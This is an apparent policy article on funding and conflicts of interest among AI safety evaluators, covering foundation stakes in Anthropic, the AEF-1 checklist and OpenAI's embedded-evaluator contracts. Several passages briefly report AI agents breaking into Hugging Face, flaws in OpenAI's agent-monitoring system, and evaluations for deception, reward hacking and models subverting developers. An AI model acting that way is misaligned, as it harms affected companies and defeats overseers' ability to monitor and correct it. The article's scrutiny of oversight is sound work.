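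Berger's distinction between Coefficient and the owner of the shares is accurate, but it may not matter much. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Tuna chairs both organisations. According to an Open Philanthropy page from before its change of name, the couple account for most of the organisation's grantmaking and cover its running costs. If Good Ventures holds the shares, a rise in Anthropic's value gives Coefficient more money to recommend grants from.

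Some of the couple's money also goes through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at public charities from which donors recommend grants. The charity reports the grants in its own name, so a tax filing may not identify the donor. An investigator who finds such a grant has to ask the recipient who gave the money.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Lawyers can then require an independent reviewer or a recusal. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary doesn't cover shares held by the donors whose money the staff recommend spending, although those shares are a larger tie than the staff's own when a grant goes to an AI evaluator.

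### What the viral accusation got wrong

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would place evaluators inside the company. Two days after Anthropic's chief executive proposed such arrangements for the whole industry, the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed that METR could not be independent, in an X post that drew nearly 5 million views. Bass (2026) argued that $7 billion of Anthropic stock makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, that this money sustains METR's funders, and that METR is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". Protos reported the claims without checking them.

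The last claim is false if taken literally, because METR refuses money from AI companies. The $7 billion figure is an upper limit, based on multiplying Forbes's maximum of 0.8% by Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, which gives $7.7 billion. The true holding could be much smaller.

Even at the maximum stake of 0.8%, the Anthropic shares probably weren't a majority of the portfolio in September. ProPublica lists $7.94 billion in assets for Good Ventures in the year to June 2024, and the latest filing that Protos found showed $10.1 billion. If the $10.1 billion included the Anthropic shares at $500 million and everything else kept its value, the shares would have made up $7.7 billion of $17.3 billion, or about 45%. Anthropic went public in November at $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At that price, a 0.8% stake would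 be worth $12 billion, or about 56% of the portfolio. Bass was therefore probably wrong in September but may have been right by late November, if the couple still hold close to the maximum.

### Whether a donated stake can still bias a finding

By giving the shares away, Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their personal financial interest in Anthropic. But the foundation now has an institutional conflict of interest, because how much good it can do depends partly on the share price.

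When a foundation owns shares in an AI company, the share price probably has only a small effect on the organisations the foundation funds. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million and gets half of it from a foundation with 45% of its assets in one AI company. The evaluator publishes a damning report, the company's shares lose half their value, and the foundation cuts every grant in proportion to its losses. The evaluator loses about $1.1 million. If the chance of a report doing that much damage is 1%, the expected loss is about $11,000.

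If the share price doesn't move, but there is a 5% chance that the donor dislikes the report enough to end the grant, the expected loss is $250,000, more than 20 times as much as in the first case. The probabilities are invented, but a single report would have to be extraordinarily damaging for the first effect to match the second. The donor's opinions therefore matter more to a grantee than the donor's shares.

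Moskovitz said in a statement to The New York Times that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A grantee who wants to please him therefore probably has more reason to report danger than to hide it. This could still bias findings, but in the opposite direction from the one critics of company money usually worry about.

Bass says both that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic and that alarming claims about AI help Anthropic by generating hype and bringing regulation that suits it. If a mild report and an alarming one both serve the company, no finding could count against his theory. To make it testable, he would have to specify which findings the money should make more common.

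TNW makes a better argument, that a sharp fall in AI companies' shares would leave the charities that hold them with less to spend on scrutiny across the field, perhaps just when it is most needed. Most of Coefficient's money so far came from Facebook, so the risk is mainly in the next wave of donations. A foundation can reduce this risk by selling the shares on a published schedule, reinvesting elsewhere, and paying multi-year grants in advance. Selling would also end the foundation's financial interest in Anthropic, which moving the shares to a charity did not do.

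### The November 2026 map

Bak-Coleman drew his map of these connections after the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. In the letter, the group asked AI companies to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman found that money runs from investors in AI companies through charities to evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks whether putting a non-profit between a company and its evaluator removes the company's influence. He invites readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that the charity was called something like "Carboniferous Giving".

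Many of these organisations grew with money from the effective altruism movement, which urges people to use evidence to find where their donations do the most good. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre that the movement's donors support, and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. He also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute.

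The table sorts some of these links by how easily they could change a finding.

| Link | How it could change a finding | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A foundation with Anthropic shares pays an organisation that tests Anthropic | The foundation could end the grant | The size of the grant, when it ends and whether the shares are still there |
| An evaluator's head used to work for OpenAI | Through unsold shares, a confidentiality agreement or a grudge | Whether he has sold any shares, and any promises he made on leaving |
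| An evaluator's head used to work for a grantmaker | Through a renewal that former colleagues decide | Whether the grantmaker now pays the evaluator |
| A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator | Hardly at all, unless one reviews the other | Whether either organisation vouches for the other's work |
| Several evaluators have similar websites | Not at all | Nothing |

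The last two links are signs of a shared social and professional circle. People with the same training and friends may choose the same tests and overlook the same dangers, even if none of them would drop an unwelcome result. Agreement between two evaluators from the same circle is therefore weaker evidence about a model than agreement between two who came to the subject separately.

Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that the investors donated their stakes. He says his point is about structure rather than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to see an evaluator as legitimate. That is a fair argument about appearances, and an evaluator that claims independence has to answer it. But his map can't show that any finding changed. He also says that the map is incomplete and that he used AI extensively to make the graphic, so each link needs checking at its source.

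A better test would compare evaluations of the same model by organisations with and without this funding, or compare how one organisation treats Anthropic and OpenAI. If Coefficient's grantees were consistently gentler on Anthropic after allowing for differences between the models, that would be a funding effect.

The oil comparison is also imperfect, because an oil investor who paid for inspections would rarely ask every oil company publicly to pump less. Even if one did, outsiders would still want to know how many shares the investor's foundation held.

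### Catastrophic risks and present harms

A more common criticism is that this money draws researchers towards possible catastrophes, such as AI systems that escape human control, and away from harms people already suffer, such as discriminatory software or lost jobs. Coefficient's method makes some shift in this direction likely, because it chooses causes by how many people they affect, how few others work on them and whether money could help. Berger told Smith that Coefficient took up AI safety because, although it seemed unlikely to matter, it would matter enormously if it did. A problem that already has many campaigners scores lower, even if it is serious.

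It is harder to establish whether the whole field has tilted. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of charitable money for AI safety and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. A dominant funder could shape the field by choosing whom to fund, like the sponsor in the example of the 100 researchers, but many researchers who study catastrophic risk would have chosen the subject anyway.

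Donors also influence a field by what they avoid funding. In a forum comment, Moskovitz wrote that some topics place a burden on the movement as well as on him and Tuna personally. His example was research on "digital minds", which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. He worried that this research would make people associate AI safety with films about conscious killer machines, and said he hoped a wider group of funders would share the burden.

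Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is poor evidence of motive, since a funder may think that protests don't work. The evidence would be stronger if Coefficient repeatedly refused many groups that want to stop AI development while funding groups that help companies continue more safely. Even then, a sincere belief that safer development is the better strategy could produce the same pattern.

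The distinction between future and present harms has also become less clear. Redwood received its grant to study AI systems that evade control, and within a year it was investigating agents that had broken into a real company.

Defenders of this funding argue that refusing it would leave researchers with only company money. This argument is too pessimistic about research on present harms, since the Ford and MacArthur foundations have funded institutes that criticise technology companies. It is more plausible for technical safety research, which needs expensive staff and has fewer donors. Finding more funders is probably the best way to reduce dependence on any one of them.

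### Fellows in newsrooms and legislatures

Charities also pay for people to work inside other institutions. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporters who cover AI and publishes the news site Transformer. Coefficient has given Tarbell $3.7 million in two grants. Tarbell says that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but that donors have no control over its reporting.

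Tarbell doesn't accept money from companies that develop the most advanced AI, and it doesn't currently accept personal donations from their employees. These rules don't cover investors, so a foundation that holds Anthropic shares could give Tarbell millions, while an Anthropic engineer can't give it $1,000. Tarbell could close this gap by asking large donors what AI shares they hold and publishing the answers.

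Transformer's article on donations by Anthropic staff is a useful example of disclosure. Next to a passage about Coefficient's co-founder, it states that Coefficient is the site's main funder, and it notes that a person it quotes is a donor to Tarbell. The editors added a disclosure about Longview Philanthropy after publication. Disclosure at the relevant sentence helps readers more than a list of donors on another page. A newspaper that hosts a Tarbell fellow should do the same, because its readers would otherwise have no reason to think of Tarbell's donors.

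The Horizon Institute for Public Service does something similar in American government. It pays fellows who work on technology policy in congressional offices and federal agencies, and Open Philanthropy was an important early funder. Small offices get expertise they could not otherwise afford. But legislative aides don't sign their work, so outsiders can't tell which hearing questions or bill clauses came from a fellow. A host office can deal with this by publishing the names of the fellow, the sponsor and the sponsor's main donors. It should also have a permanent staff member review any advice on a bill that the sponsor's donors have lobbied for.

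According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic created Claude Corps with the non-profit CodePath. The scheme will place 1,000 people in non-profits at a cost of $150 million. Anthropic itself pays, so a non-profit that hosts a fellow is directly tied to the company through in-kind support. One critic told Fortune that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving it to the companies.

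### Money from company foundations and staff

The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW. One of its main areas is "AI resilience", which covers preparing society for risks from AI. It also hired a Coefficient manager, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on using AI against disease. The foundation holds roughly a quarter of OpenAI's shares and appoints the company's board, so a researcher who studies OpenAI on a grant from the foundation is taking money from the body that controls the company. The researcher should disclose the grant as if OpenAI had paid it, even though the foundation is a charity.

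Anthropic has promised a new Public Benefit Fund 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the November valuation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* describes the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company that may give to non-profits. A charity would have to spend its money on charitable purposes and keep out of its founders' private business, but Anthropic writes the fund's rules. Until Anthropic hands control of the fund to someone else, researchers should treat the fund's grants as company money.

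Individual employees are harder to classify. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, or about $112 billion at the listing price, and about half of the staff take part in a scheme that matches donations of shares. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The pledges aren't binding, so the final sums are uncertain.

If 500 engineers give to an evaluator through the same adviser, they could together have a great deal of power over it, even though one engineer who gives $500 has little. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the current version, has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to possible reviewers. A reviewer that depended on those donations might meet the rule because it owned no shares,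 yet still be afraid to annoy its donors.

METR turns down money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts company money. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had, as of March 2026, no published policy on gifts from the staff of leading AI companies. A short policy would cap the share of a group's budget that comes from one company's current and former staff combined, and count gifts made through an adviser towards that cap.

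Coefficient also has a prospective tie to Anthropic through the donors it hopes to attract. It invites donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger replied that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic in January 2025. He no longer ran the grantmaker by then, so the marriage matters less than the prospect of new donors. A grantmaker that hopes to win Anthropic's newly rich employees as donors has some reason to avoid funding the people they most dislike. Coefficient could publish how much of its AI budget comes from such donors and let them give only to a general pool.

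### Two pooled funds

The independence of a pooled fund depends on who runs it and on whether the outside money is really from outside.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives? | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and private donors | Governments, companies including Anthropic, and charities |
| Who runs it? | The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association | The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body |
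| Main weakness | The companies under study control the manager | The manager needs the companies' cooperation |

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million. One of its private donors was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had led the 2021 funding round for Anthropic that Moskovitz joined. Counting the fund's money as part company and part charity would therefore overstate how much came from people with no stake in the companies. Since the Forum took over managing the fund in 2025, an outside scientist who wants to know why a proposal was rejected has to ask an organisation whose members might not have wanted the proposal made.

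The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Because a government institute leads the project, no company can replace its manager. But the institute also tests the companies' models, often before release, and needs their permission, so it has some reason to avoid projects that would embarrass a contributor, even if no contributor asks it to.

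The institute could protect itself by having outside reviewers score the proposals before anyone who negotiates with the companies sees them. It could then publish the reviewers' ties and any case in which it overruled their ranking.

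## Outside evaluators: contracts on payment, access and publication

Even an evaluator that turns down company money needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The two sides write the conditions into a contract, and the developer can refuse the deal if it dislikes them. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such teams usually get limited access and little time. In 2026 some developers began letting evaluators work on their premises, where evaluators can see far more.

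### A contract, clause by clause

Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, agreed in November 2026 to send staff to work inside OpenAI for six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the main terms, which cover almost everything such a contract has to settle.

OpenAI chose Transluce and must also approve each person Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Checking people who will handle secret software is reasonable, but a developer is a poor judge of conflicts. OpenAI has much more reason to reject someone who used to work for a rival than someone who hopes for a job at OpenAI. A better clause would let the developer object only on listed security grounds, leave conflicts to the evaluator, and bar the developer from recruiting the embedded staff until some months after the report comes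 out.

Transluce and its staff take no payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace, but this in-kind support is of little use to Transluce once the pilot ends. If a developer pays a fee, the contract should fix the amount in advance and keep it payable if the work stops early. Otherwise the developer could save money by ending an assessment that was going badly for it. Free use of models for the evaluator's other research needs its own clause with an end date, so the developer can't withdraw it after a harsh report.

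The pilot has a narrow scope. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training and assess whether they catch problems such as deception or "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. It will therefore check the models themselves only indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own association, also describes outside assessments largely as a way to confirm the companies' claims and build confidence in them. Such checks are useful, but an evaluator that checks only the developer's claims won't find a danger the developer hasn't thought of. A good scope clause therefore reserves some time for the evaluator to investigate whatever worries it most.

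Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the raw text the models write while reasoning. It can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts of earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This clause adds no expense and gives OpenAI a reason to consider refusals more carefully.

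Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second phrase is too broad, because it also covers embarrassing incidents that no outsider has heard about. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results on internal-only models, so the public could miss the most alarming results, such as those on a model that a company holds back because it behaves badly.

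The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes that OpenAI's contact person and executives have failed to settle. It is more independent than the executives, but it belongs to the foundation that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Transluce, which calls the committee independent, therefore makes its final appeal to a body with a financial interest in how the public receives the report. An arbitrator whom both sides choose in advance would be better.

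In the last clause, OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. The pilot starts in early December, so Transluce will probably be finishing its first report while it negotiates the second contract. Transluce disclosed the plan, but it would be safer to sign the second contract before writing the first report.

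### METR and the evaluators that sell services

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has not accepted funding from AI companies and doesn't charge them for its assessments. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, or donations made at those employees' direction, including through a donor-advised fund.

METR depends on gifts from foundations and individuals. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, so METR has ties to government bodies that oversee the same companies. The ban on employees' donations doesn't cover investors or former employees. One donor, for example, is Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded.

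METR accepts large amounts of free model use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter and bill the use of their models. METR uses the tokens for engineering and general research as well as for evaluations, and those uses carry different risks. An evaluator shouldn't have to pay to test the model it is judging, just as a financial auditor doesn't pay to see the accounts. But METR would otherwise have to buy the tokens it uses for everyday engineering, so those free tokens save it money.

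METR's tie to the companies would be easier to judge if it published the list price of what each company supplied. METR could also use donations to buy the tokens for its everyday work and accept free use only for evaluations. It would still depend on the companies for unreleased models, which nobody can buy.

METR judges conflicts of interest by the test that Bak-Coleman borrowed, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment less. It tries to mitigate conflicts and discloses the remaining ones in its reports. Free tokens from five rival companies might pass the test, since no single company gains much from them. Job talks like those during METR's November assessment of Anthropic probably fail it, although METR disclosed them. METR itself decides what a reasonable outsider would think, which weakens the test. A small panel of people with no ties to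 the field could apply it instead.

Other evaluators sell their services. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deceptive models, once had a contract to develop such tests for the UK's AI Security Institute. In an early account, Apollo said it had also tested an OpenAI service before launch and advised AI developers. Goodfire sells a platform for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

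An evaluator can sell services and still be independent. One with thirty clients may be harder to pressure than one with three donors, and it can hire more people without waiting for a grant. The main danger is that the developer may also buy something else from the evaluator, such as software or consulting. A critical report could then cost the evaluator much more than the fee for writing it.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

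The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of research organisations described earlier, has a standard for contracts like these. *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* includes a checklist of questions about control, money and staff. An evaluator publishes its answers with its report, so readers can see the conditions under which it worked. Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, were early users.

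On 18 September 2026 the Forum published a separate open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own them, govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
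2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Developers may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
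4. Developers should not retaliate, for instance with a lawsuit, and evaluators need funding that will survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. That includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The third condition is the most useful for someone drafting a contract, because it gives a closed list of reasons for redaction that does not include "other non-public information". The fourth is the hardest to meet. Nobody has yet set up the funding it requires, although a pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose could supply it.

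The signatories include academics such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also staff of METR and Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity. If developers adopted the letter's conditions, those organisations would get better access, and some of their commercial competitors would be ineligible. That is a reason to compare the conditions with practice in other fields, where a ban on fees that depend on the result is hardly controversial.

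### What the AEF-1 checklist misses

In his December 2026 article, Bak-Coleman argued that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. People involved in the Forum had pointed him to the standard after his first article about their ties to the industry. He also complained that about a third of the standard's 39 references are to its authors' own work, and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest.

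Section 2.4 of the standard, a general clause, requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist then asks about specific ties.

| Gap | What AEF-1 covers | Does the objection hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent jobs and consulting | Whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor | Yes for the checklist, though the general clause could cover them |
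| Job offers | The same question | Yes for the checklist, though METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks anyway |
| Competitors' stakes | The developer under test may not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shares | In part, because a competitor's control is not expressly barred |
| Relatives | The general clause | Largely, because no specific question would catch a brother's or sister's shares |
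| Hope of future access | No specific question | Yes, but an evaluator's form can't bind a developer |

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of the first gap. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the safety document published with its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

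Neither case shows that a finding changed, and people who have worked inside a company often know best where to look. But a former employee may still own shares or have friends whose work is under review, and readers can't allow for that unless they know about the job. This is why medical and scientific journals ask about ties from the past three to five years.

The general clause partly answers Bak-Coleman. An evaluator that completed the checklist truthfully but didn't disclose a job offer would still break section 2.4. But people filling in forms tend to answer only the questions asked, and readers who see reassuring answers are unlikely to wonder what the form left out. The checklist needs one more question, such as "In the past four years, has anyone working on this evaluation, or a close relative, worked for, advised, held shares in or discussed a job with the developer or a competitor?"

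The September letter partly closes the gap on competitors by ruling out evaluators that *any* frontier AI company owns or governs. It would probably still allow a minority stake like Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire, if Anthropic has no control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

Evaluators' hope of future access is the most serious of the five gaps, and better disclosure does the least to fix it. Either the developer has to fix it, for example by signing a contract that covers several models in advance, or someone else has to decide which evaluators get access. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, the same problem as with the charities that hold Anthropic shares.

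He goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". Loopholes in a disclosure form mean readers might not find some things out, but to show capture he would need evidence that evaluators had been serving the companies.

### From the Hugging Face review to the dismissals

The dispute over these terms began with the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and METR publicly reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The number was embarrassing for OpenAI, but the company could not have kept the incident itself quiet, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

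On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down and pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic acted first, choosing Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September, the day of the Forum's letter. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's". Both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will also work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

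The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be a tiny share of Accenture's revenue, which is in the tens of billions. Accenture as a whole could afford to lose the contract, but Faculty is much smaller, and its managers would find it harder to write a report that put the contract at risk.

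Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If it earns significant money from installing Anthropic's models for clients, the arrangement would fail the first condition in the Forum's letter. The two companies could settle the question by publishing how much other business they do together.

Anthropic paid one evaluator and was also talking to METR, which would use its own money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

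Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. The three said OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing company secrets.

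OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. OpenAI gave no details because it prefers to keep employment matters private. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

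Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less outspoken. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the evaluators OpenAI signed in November.

The three also warned that their dismissal would have a chilling effect on their former colleagues. That could happen even if OpenAI was justified in dismissing them, because an employee who isn't sure what counts as sensitive will say as little as possible to an embedded evaluator. A contract can reduce the problem by listing what staff may discuss and barring OpenAI from disciplining anyone for an honest answer within those limits.

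Control over publication was the other point of contention that month. On 22 October METR and Redwood described a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, in which each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary, ten weeks after the pilot ended. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Some of their earlier agreements had allowed such disclosure. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

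### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In the table, a "checkpoint" is a version of a model saved partway through training, and "reinforcement learning" is training in which a model learns from rewards.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks |
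| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring records | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts |
| Staff contact | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Unclear, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | Unclear | No interviews in the published terms |
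| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | None, under METR's general rule | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Known ties | Earlier testing and joint research with OpenAI | Investment from Anthropic in 2025, reported takeover interest from OpenAI | Free model use, a former OpenAI employee on the staff | A former OpenAI adviser co-wrote an earlier report |

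In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the agreements, but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees, and says its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House AI accord it had signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The word "some" is accurate, but it makes this a much smaller promise than Altman's.

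Apollo has the largest team, with six people who will spend four months at OpenAI. That is about 100 person-weeks, compared with about six person-weeks for the two researchers in the summer pilot. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers and that OpenAI's staff could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Finding any of them false would be serious.

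OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

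Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, said the assessors had deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

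METR may have the most freedom within its limits. OpenAI chose the training run and the records, but METR decides what to look for in them, including misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. When OpenAI announced a second METR assessment, of the monitoring system, the agreement was only preliminary.

Goodfire's role is different from the other three. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its freedom, but a company that OpenAI recently wanted to buy, and may want to buy again, is a poor choice for a judgement that outsiders will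 trust. The agreement makes more sense as a purchase of expertise, and OpenAI could remove the confusion by describing it that way.

### Which limits protect secrets and which protect reputations

Companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators see. METR has worked with five competing developers, and Accenture intends to serve several. Even an honest evaluator will remember how one company trains its models when starting work at the next. Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals.

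Security is the second reason. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outsiders need to examine more than a model's answers, but that this creates risks from insiders, cyberattacks and careless procedures. It recommends layers of protection around deep access and does not treat the risks as grounds for refusing it. A report on the same risks by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, discloses that Google supported it (RUSI, 2026). Google is one of the companies that would have to grant the access, which matters to anyone using the report to decide how much access is safe.

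Customers' data is the third reason and the least disputed, since the Forum's letter makes an exception for it too.

A clause protects a secret, rather than a reputation, if the developer would still want to use it when the evaluator's report is favorable. The developer would still want to remove a description of its training method from such a report, but not a sentence saying that its safeguards worked.

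By that standard, the summer pilot's strict equipment rules are about security. OpenAI issued the devices, they never left the building, and staff accompanied the researchers on site. Apollo's redaction clause is also mostly about secrets, since it expressly rules out deleting a finding just for being unfavourable. OpenAI accepted the same limit on what it may withhold from Apollo during the work.

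The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is harder to classify. Competitors can learn a company's plans from results on an unreleased model. But the company could protect those plans without a permanent ban, either by delaying the results until the model's release or by letting Transluce describe the misbehaviour without revealing the model's abilities.

The list of approved employees has a similar problem. It stops a junior engineer from discussing an unrelated project with an outsider, but it also stops an engineer who thinks a safety test was badly designed from telling the evaluators. Excluding Slack protects customers' details and private conversations, but it also keeps evaluators from seeing the frank remarks they would most like to read. OpenAI could let them search the channels that concern the systems under review, as its own investigators presumably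 can.

The rule that stopped METR and Redwood from disclosing redactions has the weakest justification. A rival learns almost nothing from a note that a passage is missing. The note could help an attacker if the passage described a flaw the company had not yet fixed, but delaying the note by a few weeks would prevent that. The later agreements are better on this point because they let Apollo and Transluce say how redactions affected their conclusions.

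OpenAI also had a legal reason for caution. In the week of the announcement, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Anything an employee told an assessor might become evidence. Requiring formal confirmation of employees' statements protects OpenAI in court and also protects readers from hearsay. But a true and damaging remark may appear in the report only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

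A company can bargain over all of this with an evaluator it has invited, but less so with a regulator. According to Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft EU measure on the European Commission's powers would cover model weights and every level of access a developer gives its own employees, which is close to what Altman promised in September.

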